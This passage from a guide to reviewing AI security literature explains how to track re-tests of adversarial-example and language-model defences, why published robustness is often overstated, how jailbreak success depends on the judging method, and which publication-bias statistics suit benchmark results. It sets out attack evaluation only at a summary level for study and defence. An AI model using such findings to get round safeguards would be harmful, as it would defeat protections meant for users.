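| Error-correcting codes | 2020 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 2020 | 48.4% | 0% |
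| Mixup inference | 2020 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 2020 | about 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 2020 | 55% | 37% |

The rows use different datasets and limits on the attacker, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Half of the defences fell below 5% accuracy. Some of the others kept a respectable accuracy, but not necessarily because of the defence. Mixup inference, which blends each image with others before classifying it, scored 43.9% on re-test, but the same model scored 42.5% without it. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered accuracy from 47% to 30%. A reviewer who doesn't record the model's accuracy without the defence could mistake both for partial successes.

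Some re-tests produce figures that don't fit such a table. One of the thirteen defences, EMPIR, had a reported accuracy of 13.5% when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The re-testers allowed changes of only up to 0.031 and measured an accuracy of 1.5%. Despite the different limits, the re-test shows that the reported accuracy was too high. An attacker who may change pixels by up to 0.1 can also make every smaller change, so the accuracy at 0.1 can't be above 1.5%.

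Croce and Hein ran one fixed set of four attacks, AutoAttack, on more than 50 models from 35 papers, rather than designing an attack for each defence. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but two models, and for all but one in a version of the test that needed slightly more computation. For 13 models it fell by more than 10%. The typical overstatement was therefore much smaller than the other two papers found.

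AutoAttack probably misses some weaknesses because it isn't adapted to each defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* notes that Croce and Hein had tested four of the same thirteen defences with AutoAttack, which only partly succeeded against two that the hand-designed attacks broke completely. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues) re-tested twelve defences for language models and achieved attack success rates above 90% against most of them. The original papers had reported rates near zero for most of the defences.

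### The RobustBench leaderboard

For image classifiers, a reviewer can look up many re-tests in one place. *RobustBench* held evaluations of more than 120 models when its developers described it. *VanillaBench*, from July 2026, covers 186 models in four tracks. Two tracks use CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The other two use CIFAR-100, with a hundred classes, and ImageNet, with a thousand.

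| Track and limit on the attacker | Models | Mean accuracy without attack | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each pixel by up to 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, overall change of up to 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100, each pixel by up to 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, each pixel by up to 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

The best model in the first track has a robust accuracy of 75.28%, so it misclassifies about a quarter of the images under a standard attack. The track's 98 models come from papers published between 2018 and 2024, so a reviewer of newer defences will need other sources.

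The mean of 53.4% is not an estimate of how well defences work in general. *VanillaBench* describes the models as adversarially trained, and adversarial training held up best in 2018. Defences that try to detect and reject hostile inputs are harder to compare, because standard tools such as AutoAttack can't test many of them directly.

The leaderboard also records each model's accuracy without an attack. A review should include this figure because a defence can reduce accuracy too much to be worth using. In the first track, the defended models' mean accuracy without an attack is 12 points below that of the best ordinary model and 7.6 points below that of ordinary models of the same or a similar design. Authors often train several networks of different sizes, some with extra data, so the reviewer should check that an entry is for the same model as in the paper before copying it. The leaderboard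 lists each model's design and whether its developers used extra data.

### How few defences have a re-test

Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that arXiv had one paper aimed at re-evaluating earlier defences for every ten defence papers. The share of defences that have been re-tested may differ from one in ten, because a single paper may cover thirteen defences and several papers may attack the same well-known one.

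Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) show in *AutoAdvExBench* how much of the literature is available for re-testing. They wanted a large collection of working defences to measure how well AI systems could break them. They started with 612,495 arXiv papers from ten years, and automatic filters left 1,652 that might describe a defence against adversarial examples. They discarded papers that didn't link to any code, checked the rest by hand, and dropped near-duplicates, such as minor variants of adversarial training, which left 211 papers.

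They then spent a few hours trying to run each codebase, but most still did not run, usually because the code needed outdated software or lacked instructions. This left 46 papers (22% of the 211), with code from 40 repositories. They stress that a paper whose code doesn't run isn't necessarily wrong. However, other researchers can't easily check its results.

The same paper mentions just over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Even if many of the 1,652 papers were not about defences, thirty would be a small share of the rest.

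Without code, re-testing is slow. Only four of the nine defences from ICLR 2018 had complete code available, and the re-testers spent five times as long rebuilding defences as attacking them. AI agents may make re-testing faster. In *AutoAdvExBench*, the best agent broke 21% of the real defences, but AI systems have since improved so much that this figure is a poor guide to what they can do now. A reviewer who uses an agent should treat a successful attack as a lead to follow up. Carlini and colleagues warn that a success in their benchmark is not definitive, because they may have simplified a defence or run it with poor settings.

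### Judging a defence that nobody has re-tested

For most defences, then, the reviewer has only the original paper. The 2019 guide contains a long list of checks for results that should be impossible, which can reveal a weak evaluation. Many of these checks need no programming.

An attacker who can change every pixel by half its full range can turn any image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy with ten classes. The paper on error-correcting codes presented a graph showing nearly 40% accuracy against attacks of that size as evidence of robustness. The attack must have been failing for technical reasons.

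An attacker who knows more about a defence should do at least as well as one who knows less. In the paper on thermometer encoding with adversarial training, the model kept 80% accuracy under the white-box attack but only 67% on images made to fool a different model. An attacker with full knowledge could have used those images too, so the white-box attack was not the strongest available. On re-test, accuracy fell to 30%. Similarly, an adaptive attack that does no better than one that ignores the defence, as happened with a version of Mixup inference, has probably not been adapted to the right thing.

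Some claims are implausible even without a re-test. One defence for handwritten digit recognition had a reported accuracy above 75% when the attacker could change 55 pixels, although changing 25 pixels is enough to make people read a different digit.

The paper should also report the threat model, the accuracy without an attack, the number of steps in the attack and whether doubling that number changed the result. If the evaluation included several attacks, robust accuracy should count only the images that the model classified correctly under all of them.

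Carlini and colleagues warn against applying the list mechanically, because some of the strongest defences known in 2019 did not satisfy every item, and a useless defence could. The re-testers of asymmetrical adversarial training, for example, thought its developers had done everything right and expected it to survive, but its accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. Passing the checks therefore doesn't show that a defence would survive a re-test. A reviewer can use them to label a result as doubtful, but not to produce a better figure.

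### Linking each claim to its re-tests

Reviewers can keep track of re-tests by treating each defence, rather than each paper, as the unit of review and recording every later test alongside the original claim. To find those tests, the reviewer runs a forward citation search from the paper that proposed the defence. A well-known defence may have thousands of citations, so it helps to filter them using the failure terms from the second search query given earlier. The reviewer has to search the full text, because a re-test may not name the defence in its title or abstract. The leaderboard and the defence's code repository are also worth checking.

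Most papers that cite a defence only repeat its claim, so they don't count as re-tests. When a paper does re-test the defence, the reviewer should copy the new result from that paper, because later papers may report it differently. For example, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports breaking seven defences, but *AutoAdvExBench* puts that number at eight.

The records for three invented defences might look like this.

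| | Defence A | Defence B | Defence C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | White-box, up to 8/255 per pixel | White-box, up to 8/255 per pixel | White-box, up to 8/255 per pixel |
| Attack in original paper | Standard, 10 steps | Adaptive, 200 steps | Standard, 40 steps |
| Original robust accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Same model without the defence | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Later test | Adaptive, up to 8/255 | None found | Adaptive, up to 16/255 |
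| Result of later test | 10% | None | 5% |
| Source of later test | Conference paper, 2021 | Search on 1 September 2026 | Preprint, 2023 |
| Status | Overturned | Untested | Untested within its threat model |

Defence C's later test let the attacker make changes twice as large as the defence claimed to withstand, so the 5% from that test is worth mentioning but doesn't replace the original 50%. Defence B has the most careful evaluation, but it still counts as untested because only its own authors have attacked it.

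If several re-tests use the same model and threat model, the reviewer should use the lowest accuracy, since each result is an upper bound on the defence's worst-case accuracy. This holds only if the re-testers ran the defence correctly. A re-test that used the original authors' code, or whose result those authors have confirmed, deserves more trust than one that relied on a reconstruction. If the original authors dispute a result, the reviewer should record both positions.

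### What untested claims do to an average

Suppose a review covers ten defences, all with the same dataset and threat model, and every paper reports a robust accuracy of 50%. Other researchers have re-tested four of them, and each of the four fell to 10%. A reviewer who copies the original figures reports a mean of 50%. Using the re-tests where they exist gives

$$\frac{4 \times 10\% + 6 \times 50\%}{10} = 34\%$$

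The 34% still takes six untested claims at face value. If those defences would fall as far as the others, the mean is 10%. In between, suppose that they would lose a share $f$ of the 40 points that the re-tested ones lost. The mean is then

$$M = 34\% - 24\% \times f$$

If the six untested defences lost half as much as the others, the mean would be 22%. If they had no robustness at all, it would be 4%, the lowest possible value.

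The reviewer can also work out how large a fall would change the conclusion. If the review would recommend this type of defence only with a mean of at least 30%, an average fall of about seven points across the six untested defences would rule out the recommendation. Eleven of the twelve figures in the re-tests listed above fell by more than that.

A reviewer can also easily count the same defence twice. Entering the four re-tests as separate studies gives 14 results with a mean of 38.6%, because the overturned claims are still in the average. A plain count of four defences overturned, six untested and none upheld avoids this problem and may be more useful to readers than any mean.

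### Whether re-testers choose easy targets

Applying the results of four re-tests to the other six defences assumes that the four were typical. Re-testers might have picked defences that looked weak, in which case the other six would do better. They might also have picked famous ones, in which case the other six might do worse, because defences accepted by top conferences could be better than average.

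Some evidence supports the first suspicion. According to *AutoAdvExBench*, academics rarely regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, so published re-tests tend to target flaws that many defences share. The re-testers in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* chose k-Winners-Take-All partly because it relied on an effect that earlier work had called a fundamental flaw. Re-tests in which a defence held may also go unpublished, as discussed under planning.

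The re-testers of the ICLR 2018 defences took every defence that met their criteria, not just those they expected to be weak. They reported the two that held, but found that the other seven failed at least partly. The thirteen defences re-tested in 2020 also included some that looked strong. The re-testers picked ME-Net, for instance, because its authors had tested it thoroughly and similar defences had already failed. Croce and Hein tested a larger sample, and almost every model in it did worse than reported.

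Easy targets therefore can't explain most of the failures in these papers. The failure rate may differ for defences from less prominent venues or from later years, when authors may have tested more carefully. It would be wrong to apply "seven out of nine" to defences from 2026.

A reviewer can check for obvious differences between the re-tested defences and the rest by comparing their year, venue, type and quality of original test. If the conclusion still depends on defences that haven't been re-tested, the best solution is to pick a few of them at random and re-test them, or ask a specialist to do it. Random choice removes the suspicion that they were picked as easy targets, but some may have no working code. Those should stay in the record as untestable, because replacing them with defences that run would bring the selection problem back.

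### Checking attacks in the same way

Attack papers also need checking against later re-tests, which usually make the threat look smaller. One example is membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If the attack works on a hospital's model, it could reveal that someone was a patient there.

To test such an attack, researchers need some records that were in the training data (members) and some that were not (non-members). The two groups must be alike in every other way. In some tests on language models, the members came from text written before the training data's cutoff date, and the non-members from text written later. An attack can then score well by using recent names and events to identify non-members, even if the model has memorised nothing.

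Suppose researchers test an attack on 500 members and 500 non-members, and it classifies 850 of the 1,000 records correctly (85%). Another team writes a simple program that looks for recent dates and names without using the model, and it classifies 880 correctly (88%). The team then builds a fair test set by randomly dividing records from the same source and period into members and non-members. On this set, the attack classifies 520 of 1,000 records correctly (52%). Guessing would give 50%, and with 1,000 records a two-point difference could easily be chance. The review should therefore record the attack as overturned on this model and replace 85% with 52%.

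The record for an attack needs slightly different fields from the record for a defence. One is how the researchers chose members and non-members, which matters as much as the limit on pixel changes does for an image defence. Another is the score of a program that never consults the model, which is a baseline like the accuracy of a model without its defence. If the original test set is public, the reviewer can often run such a program without access to the model, so this check takes much less work than re-testing a defence.

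A flawed test set also undermines papers on defences against membership inference. If an attack succeeds only because the non-members are newer than the members, a lower success rate with the defence doesn't show that the model leaks less. The reviewer should mark that defence as untested until someone repeats the experiment with a fair test set.

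## Testing for missing results: what the statistics can and cannot show

A reviewer who has a record for every defence may still suspect that failures are missing from the list. Reviewers in medicine, psychology and ecology use statistical methods to look for the pattern that missing studies would leave among the published ones, and some of these methods also produce a corrected average. But most of them only work if studies differ widely in precision, and AI security studies may not, because researchers tend to test on the same few benchmarks.

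### The funnel plot

A study's standard error is the typical distance between its result and the result that unlimited data would have given. A funnel plot has one point per study, with the result on the horizontal axis and the standard error on the vertical axis, smallest at the top. According to *Driving factors of auditory category learning success* (2025), a meta-analysis of how people learn to tell sounds apart, when no results are missing, small studies should scatter widely at the bottom and large ones should lie close together at the top, like an upside-down funnel.

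Experiments on whether a warning label helps office workers spot phishing emails written by AI might involve 30 workers or 1,000. Researchers lose little by abandoning a small experiment, and with so few people only a large effect will be statistically significant. An experiment with 1,000 workers costs too much to abandon, so researchers will probably publish it whatever the result. If small experiments with poor results stay unpublished, one bottom corner of the funnel plot is empty and the published average is too high.

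An empty corner of the funnel plot can have causes other than publication bias. In small experiments, the researchers may explain the label to each worker in person, which makes the label more effective. Statisticians therefore call the pattern a small-study effect and treat publication bias as one possible explanation. Judging the plot's shape by eye is also unreliable. *Detecting, quantifying and adjusting for publication bias in meta-analyses* (Mueller, Meerpohl and colleagues, 2013) notes the criticism that this depends too much on the observer's impression.

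### Egger's regression

Egger's regression replaces the visual judgement with a straight line fitted through the points:

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 SE_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the result of study $i$, $SE_i$ its standard error and $\varepsilon_i$ the remaining scatter. The fit gives more weight to precise studies. The slope $\beta_1$ is close to zero if the funnel is symmetrical. The test is positive if the slope differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

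Suppose the experiments in the phishing example fall into three equal-sized groups, with standard errors of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points and average reported improvements of 3, 7 and 11 points. The slope is then 2, so the reported improvement grows by two points for each extra point of standard error.

The test assumes that the true effect is unrelated to study size, that the results are independent, and that a study's standard error doesn't depend on its result. It also needs enough studies. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which concerns programmers, applied it only to sets of at least ten results, following guidance from Cochrane, which produces medical reviews.

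### Trim-and-fill

Trim-and-fill estimates how many studies are missing and what the average would be with them included. The analyst removes the most extreme results from the crowded side of the funnel plot until the rest are symmetrical, and finds their centre. The analyst then puts the removed results back, adds a mirror image of each across that centre, and recalculates the average.

The mirror images are invented data. They are reasonable stand-ins for the missing studies only if those studies had the least favourable results and their absence caused the asymmetry. If small studies differ for some other reason, the analyst adds studies that never existed.

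Trim-and-fill and Egger's regression can disagree about the same data. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) is a self-updating meta-analysis of experiments in which people work with AI. For one outcome, improvement over people working alone, Egger's test was strongly positive (p<0.001), with larger effects in smaller experiments. Trim-and-fill added no studies and left the average unchanged, so a reader who saw only that result would have missed the pattern. The methods can disagree because Egger's test measures a trend across all the experiments, while trim-and-fill depends on a surplus of extreme results on one side.

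### PET-PEESE

PET-PEESE is a pair of regressions for correcting the average. PET, the precision-effect test, fits the same line as Egger's regression and takes $\beta_0$, the predicted result of a study with no sampling error, as the corrected average. In the phishing example this is 1 point, compared with 3.7 points for the usual weighted average of the published experiments.

PET tends to correct too much when there is a real effect. Very precise studies find the effect and reach publication anyway, so the bias is small at the top of the funnel and grows quickly lower down. PEESE, the precision-effect estimate with standard errors, allows for this curve by squaring the standard error:

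$$y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 SE_i^2 + \varepsilon_i$$

It gives 2.7 points in the example. Analysts normally run PET first and switch to PEESE if the PET estimate differs significantly from zero.

Changing only the curve moved the estimate from 1 point to 2.7. Both methods extrapolate to a hypothetical, perfectly precise study, so they need some real studies that are highly precise. If all the standard errors are similar, a small change in the line's slope can change the estimate substantially.

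### Selection models

A selection model describes how studies come to be published. In a simple version, every statistically significant study has the same chance of publication, and the chance for a non-significant one is lower by a factor $w$. The published results then follow the distribution

$$f_{\text{pub}}(y) = \frac{w(y)\,f(y)}{\int w(u)\,f(u)\,du}$$

where $f$ is the distribution of results among all studies, published or not, and $w(y)$ is 1 for significant results and $w$ for the rest. A computer searches for the average, the spread and the value of $w$ that best fit the published results. A value of 0.1 means that a significant result is ten times as likely to be published.

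This is the ratio $a/b$ from the planning stage, which we can't work out from a count of published successes and failures. A selection model estimates it by assuming that $f$, the true distribution of results, has a particular shape, usually a bell curve. If the number of published results drops sharply where they stop being significant, the model treats the drop as the effect of selection. The estimate will be wrong if the true distribution has another shape or if editors and referees select by some other rule.

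In AI security, referees probably select papers on something other than statistical significance, because few authors seem to test for it. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) lists recent papers that measure attack success rates on chatbots, and finds statistical tests in only about 5% of them. Referees are more likely to compare a new defence with the best existing one, and that standard changes from year to year.

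### Ecology, where reviewers could apply corrections

The registered report *Publication bias impacts on effect size, statistical power, and magnitude* (Yang, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues, 2023) used such corrections to reanalyse 87 meta-analyses in ecology and evolutionary biology, which together contained 17,638 results from 4,250 studies.

They extended Egger's regression in two ways. They allowed for several results coming from the same study, and they added the year of publication, because striking results may appear sooner than dull ones. To correct an average, they used the squared standard error:

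$$y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 SE_i^2 + \beta_2(\text{year}_i - \text{latest year}) + \dots$$

The corrected average $\beta_0$ is the predicted result of a perfectly precise study published in the latest year. After the correction, 33 of the 50 statistically significant averages (66%) were no longer significant. Yang and colleagues estimate that publication bias inflated the averages by at least 0.12 standard deviations.

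Extrapolating to a perfect study usually widens the confidence interval, so an average can lose significance without shrinking much. The 66% therefore doesn't mean that two-thirds of the effects are imaginary. In 47 of the 87 meta-analyses, a slope had the opposite sign from the one publication bias would produce, presumably because the studies differed in ways the regression couldn't account for. Yang and colleagues say the corrected averages may still be too high or too low.

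The correction could be attempted because ecological studies vary in size and the analysis was restricted to three standard measures of effect. The analysis left out 20 meta-analyses that used other measures, including some proportions. Robust accuracy and attack success rate, which are used in AI security research, are also proportions.

To examine the stage at which the bias arises, *The significance gap* (Žanko and Culina) compared 26,547 results from 359 ecological studies in five prominent journals with 104,418 results that reviewers had extracted for 464 meta-analyses. In the journals, 98.9% of studies contained at least one significant result, compared with 63.6% of studies in the meta-analyses. The gap was much smaller for individual results, with 49.7% significant in the journals and 41.1% in the meta-analyses.

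They conclude that a study apparently needs one significant finding to be published, but its authors freely report null results alongside it. The 98.9% is weak support for this. The typical journal study contained 30 results, and if each has an even chance of being significant, almost every study will have at least one by luck. Žanko and Culina calculate that chance alone would produce 99.0%. When they drew one result at random from each study, the gap shrank to 60% versus 46%. The two collections also contain different kinds of statistics, and neither includes unpublished work.

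Significant results were more common in the main text (60.1%) than in the supplements (48.5%), so reviewers who extract results from appendices may offset some of the bias. In AI security, this means recording the outcome of every attack in a paper, including the doctoral student's 3% result if she reported it in an appendix. The reviewer shouldn't average those outcomes, because the strongest attack determines the robust accuracy.

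### Why benchmark results have no funnel shape

The standard error of a robust accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ test images is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Researchers often test image defences on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, or on 1,000 of them if the attack is slow. The formula gives these standard errors, in percentage points:

| Robust accuracy | 10,000 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
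| 5% | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 30% | 0.46 | 1.45 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.58 |

If forty papers report accuracies around 50% on the full set, all forty points lie at almost the same height on the funnel plot. The plot then has no wide base or narrow top, so missing results can't appear as a gap in one corner.

The process that creates the funnel in other fields is also absent. A small phishing experiment is more likely to be abandoned than a large one because less money has gone into it. But the student who gives up on her blurring filter has already tested it on the same 10,000 images as everyone else, so her missing result would have had the same standard error as the published ones.

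Running Egger's regression anyway can suggest publication bias where there is none. In the table, the standard error rises with accuracy up to 50%, purely because of the formula. A complete and unbiased record of defences with accuracies between 10% and 50% would therefore show higher accuracies at larger standard errors, the pattern publication bias produces. Attack success rates between 50% and 100% would show the opposite pattern.

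Yang and colleagues had a similar problem with two of their measures and, where they could, replaced the standard error with a quantity that depends only on sample size. Papers that share a benchmark have the same sample size, so this quantity is the same for all of them and the slope cannot be calculated.

Mixing papers that used 1,000 images with papers that used 10,000 creates some spread in sample size, but it may mislead. Researchers tend to use fewer images when an attack needs a lot of computing, and a more thorough attack usually gives a lower robust accuracy. The smaller studies would then report lower robust accuracy because their attacks were more thorough, which could cancel out or reverse the pattern that publication bias produces.

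Medical trials are much better suited to the method because their sizes vary widely, even when they address the same question. *Label-invariant models for the analysis of meta-epidemiological data* (2017) covers 2,091 trials in 179 meta-analyses. Compared with larger trials, those with fewer than 100 participants exaggerated treatment effects by 15% on average. But half of these meta-analyses contained nine trials or fewer, below the usual minimum of ten for Egger's test.

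Some AI security studies resemble medical trials. Studies of whether people can recognise deepfakes or AI-written phishing emails recruit different numbers of participants, at real cost, and a reviewer with enough of these studies could reasonably draw a funnel plot.

### Training runs, shared images and different definitions of success

The standard errors in the table are also too small, because they cover only the choice of test images and leave out the variation between training runs. In the earlier example of five runs, the standard deviation is 3.2 points. An author who trains once and tests on 10,000 images has a total error of

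$$\sqrt{0.50^2 + 3.16^2} \approx 3.2 \text{ points}$$

With 1,000 images, the error is 3.5 points. Using ten times as many images reduces the error by only about a tenth, so two papers that seem to differ greatly in precision are nearly equal. A reviewer can rarely correct for this because repeated runs are seldom reported (for 6.9% of the experiments in the review of GAN defences).

Shared test images create a different problem, because traditional meta-analysis assumes independent results (Fisher and Tipton, 2015, *robumeta*). If the CIFAR-10 test images happen to be slightly harder than average, every defence tested on them scores slightly too low. Forty independent samples would reduce the standard error of the average from 0.5 points to 0.08, but if the forty papers share all of their error, it stays at 0.5. Fisher and Tipton's software can handle groups of related results, such as several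 from one paper, but it needs many separate groups, and forty papers that use one dataset are closer to a single group.

Papers also differ in what they count as success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight jailbreak attacks, which use prompts to get round a chatbot's restrictions, on three models and judged the responses in three ways. Jailbreaks written in less common languages had an average success rate of 96.0% when a program searched the responses for keywords, but 2.7% when a language model judged them against detailed instructions. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two other attacks.

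Differences of this size would hide any sign of publication bias. Dividing the papers into comparable groups helps, but it soon leaves few papers in each. If forty defences are spread evenly over two datasets, two limits on the attacker and two levels of access, each group has five. In the review of GAN defences, none of the 150 candidate comparisons was similar enough to combine.

### What reviewers in and near AI security have done

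Some reviewers use the word "meta-analysis" for scoring studies rather than combining their results. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) covers attacks that change a single pixel of an image. Its methods section describes a "quantitative meta-analysis" of 32 studies, but this consists of scoring each study for reproducibility, variety of datasets and rigour. Such scores help in judging how careful the research was, but a funnel plot needs each study's success rate and standard error. Morshed and colleagues had good reason to worry about missing evidence, since they could not obtain 25 of the 73 reports they sought and excluded one manuscript because it was unpublished.

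PeerJ's *Review History* contains the referees' comments on a meta-analysis of AI systems that detect intrusions into networks of connected devices. The meta-analysis combined results from 51 studies and reported that AI methods were 21.15% more accurate than traditional ones. It also reported an asymmetrical funnel plot. One referee asked for Egger's test to support the claim of publication bias. The same referee asked how the meta-analysis had made studies with different metrics, datasets and models comparable, and suggested presenting the work as a qualitative review instead.

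The question about comparability should come first, because asymmetry among results that measure different things has no clear meaning. The referee also objected to using accuracy as a measure. If 99% of network traffic is harmless, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate. The journal accepted a revised version in October 2025.

*A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* takes a sounder approach. In a re-identification attack, someone works out who the records in an anonymised dataset belong to. The attacks in the review had re-identified 26.2% of records on average. The reviewers suspected that unsuccessful attacks had gone unpublished, and calculated that 23 of them would pull the average significantly below 26.2% if each had re-identified 10% of records.

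This gives readers a number they can judge, but it doesn't test for publication bias. The review covered only 14 studies, so 23 more would be a lot. But hospitals and companies may test their own data without publishing the results. The average also calls for caution, because only one published attack was on health data anonymised to current standards, and its success rate was low.

### Why a non-significant test proves little

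*A Meta-analysis of College Students' Intention to Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treated a symmetrical funnel plot and an Egger's test with p above 0.05 as evidence that there was no publication bias. This is a common mistake, because a high p-value means only that the data are compatible with no bias, and they may be equally compatible with a great deal of it.

According to simulations that Yang and colleagues cite, a test for small-study effects has only a 21% chance of detecting a moderate effect in a medical meta-analysis of ten studies. Suppose that half of all such meta-analyses have an effect of this size, the other half have none, and the test gives a false alarm in 5% of those with none. Of 200 meta-analyses, 79 with the effect and 95 without it would pass the test. Passing therefore lowers the probability of a small-study effect from 50% to 45%.

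In ecology, for example, only 15 of 87 meta-analyses (17%) had a significant small-study effect on their own, so a reader who took them one at a time would have concluded that the other 72 had no such effect. But when Yang and colleagues combined the 87 regression slopes, the overall effect was clearly significant.

*Performance of AI in Predicting the Progression of Gestational Diabetes* reports that Egger's test was non-significant for all five performance measures. It first interprets this to mean that bias had probably not affected the averages much, but then warns that the test is weak with fewer than ten studies and calls its conclusion provisional.

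A negative Egger's test also applies only to the outcome tested. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) reports a negative test for whether people and AI together outperform the better of the two alone (p=0.438), but a positive one for whether they outperform people alone (p=0.002). The paper suggests that researchers and journals care more about the second comparison. In AI security, a negative test for accuracy without an attack would give no reassurance about robust accuracy, which is what defence papers compete on.

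Even the 21% figure is too high for results from a shared benchmark. If missing and published studies have the same standard error, the test has no real chance of detecting the bias. A reviewer in this position should leave the test out and explain why.

### Substitutes for the tests

A stated selection scenario is the easiest substitute. The odds formula from the planning stage does this for success rates, and a similar calculation works for averages. If $n$ published defences have a mean robust accuracy $P$, the number of missing defences with mean $U$ that would pull the overall mean down to a threshold $T$ is

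$$m = n\,\frac{P-T}{T-U}$$

With 30 published defences at 45%, a threshold of 30% and missing defences at 10%, the answer is 22.5, so the recommendation would fail if researchers had left 23 such defences unpublished. That is fewer than one for each published defence. The reviewer can ask authors how many other ideas they tried and dropped, and compare their answers with this number. $P$ should come from re-tests where they exist.

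If a reviewer knows how many studies are missing, as with paywalled reports, they can calculate best-case and worst-case bounds without assuming anything about the missing results. They can't do this for abandoned experiments, because nobody knows how many there were.

A direct comparison of published and unpublished studies avoids the main weakness of the funnel plot. It uses publication status itself instead of inferring it from the standard error, so it works even though every study has the same precision. ICLR's public record of rejected papers makes this comparison possible for some defences. The reviewer would collect accepted and rejected papers with the same dataset and threat model, preferably run the same attack on all of them, and compare the two groups' mean results.

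Comparing accepted and rejected papers requires a large sample. In an invented example, 25 accepted defences have a mean robust accuracy of 48% and 25 rejected ones a mean of 42%, with a standard deviation of 12 points in each group. The 95% confidence interval for the six-point difference runs from about −1 to 13, so the difference could be due to chance. With 100 papers in each group, the interval would run from about 3 to 9. Even then, the comparison would measure only the bias in how referees choose between submissions, because papers that were never submitted would be in neither group.

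ROB-ME ("risk of bias due to missing evidence") is a tool that medical reviewers use to make a structured judgement when statistics can't settle whether results are missing. The reviewer first decides which combined results to assess. For each one, the reviewer lists the eligible studies in a table and marks whether each study's result is available and, if not, whether it might be missing because of what it showed. The reviewer then considers how likely it is that whole studies are missing, and rates the combined result's risk of bias as "low", "some concerns" or "high".

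For a review of defences, part of the table might look like this:

| Paper | Result under standard attack | Result under adaptive attack | Possible reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 | Reported | Reported | No gap |
| Paper 2 | Reported | Never mentioned | The authors may not have run the attack |
| Paper 3 | Reported | Described in the methods, but no result given | The result may have been poor |
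| Paper 4 | Reported | "Similar", with no figure | The authors may have had little space |

Paper 3 is the most worrying, because its authors evidently planned the test and had a reason to hide a bad outcome. In medicine, reviewers can often identify such cases by comparing a paper with the trial's entry in a public register. AI security has no such register, but a code repository sometimes contains a script for an attack that the paper never mentions. If Paper 2's repository contained such a script, the reviewer would have grounds to treat Paper 2 like Paper 3 and to ask its authors for the result.

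The rating still depends on judgement, and two reviewers may disagree, so each should record their reasons. If one paper in forty resembles Paper 3, its missing result can hardly change the average, and the reviewer might choose "some concerns" because unpublished studies probably exist. If ten papers in forty resemble it, the risk of bias is high, whatever a funnel plot looks like.

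## Reporting what is missing, and judging a finished review

After judging how much evidence is missing, a reviewer has to report that judgement in enough detail for readers to check it and see how it affects the conclusion. Many reviewers only add a sentence near the end saying that publication bias is possible. That is true of almost every review, so readers learn very little from it about the one they are reading.

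### What a review has to disclose

*In Crowd Veritas* (2025) summarises the 27 items of the PRISMA 2020 checklist and then uses them in a review of cognitive biases. A reader worried about missing evidence mainly needs the searches, the number of records at each stage, the reasons records were lost, the protocol and the data.

The reviewer should print every search string exactly as entered, along with the database, the platform used to reach it, any limits on date or language, and the day of the search.

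*Hyperbaric Oxygen Therapy and Female Infertility*, a small medical review, reports these counts clearly. The reviewers found 76 records, removed 17 and screened the other 59 by title and abstract. They excluded 44 and sought the full text of the remaining 15. They could not download four, read the other 11, excluded nine for stated reasons and kept two. Because the four are counted separately from the nine, readers can see that more than a quarter of the 15 reports were never read in full. If the four were eligible at the same rate as the other 11, the review is probably missing about one study, which is a large gap in a review of two.

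The standard PRISMA diagram has a box for the number of reports not retrieved but no space for the reasons. The reviewer has to add the reasons, preferably in an appendix that lists each missing paper, the steps taken to get it and why they failed. Readers with better library access can then look for the papers. The main text should also say that nobody knows whether the missing papers were eligible, as *Circulating miRNAs and Multivariate Biomarker Signatures in Ovarian Cancer* does for two reports.

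Labeling unreviewed studies is equally useful. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026) covers 23 studies and identifies the eight that had not passed peer review, so a reader who distrusts preprints can see what the other 15 support.

A protocol registered before the search lets readers check whether the reviewers changed the rules after seeing the papers. The ovarian cancer reviewers used PROSPERO, a register for health reviews. Reviewers in AI security can use the Open Science Framework (OSF), a public archive for research plans and data. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity*, the review that could not obtain 410 reports, deposited its protocol there only afterwards and states that this is not preregistration. The record shows that Scopus was added later, but it can't prove which rules were fixed in advance.

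The review's data table should have a row for each study or defence, listing every number the review uses, where in the paper it came from and any later re-tests. The table should be public from the start. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate the safety of language models, follows PRISMA 2020 and PRISMA-S, an extension for reporting searches. But its protocol, search record and screening documents are available only on "reasonable request".

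Requests for data often fail. Nguyen, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility of meta-analytic results in systematic reviews of interventions*, asked 118 health review authors for their data and analysis code. Only 22 sent anything, after an average of 37 days, and most of the others never replied. Nguyen and colleagues could still reproduce 104 of 121 meta-analyses, mainly because the published articles contained the necessary numbers.

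### Lowering certainty under GRADE

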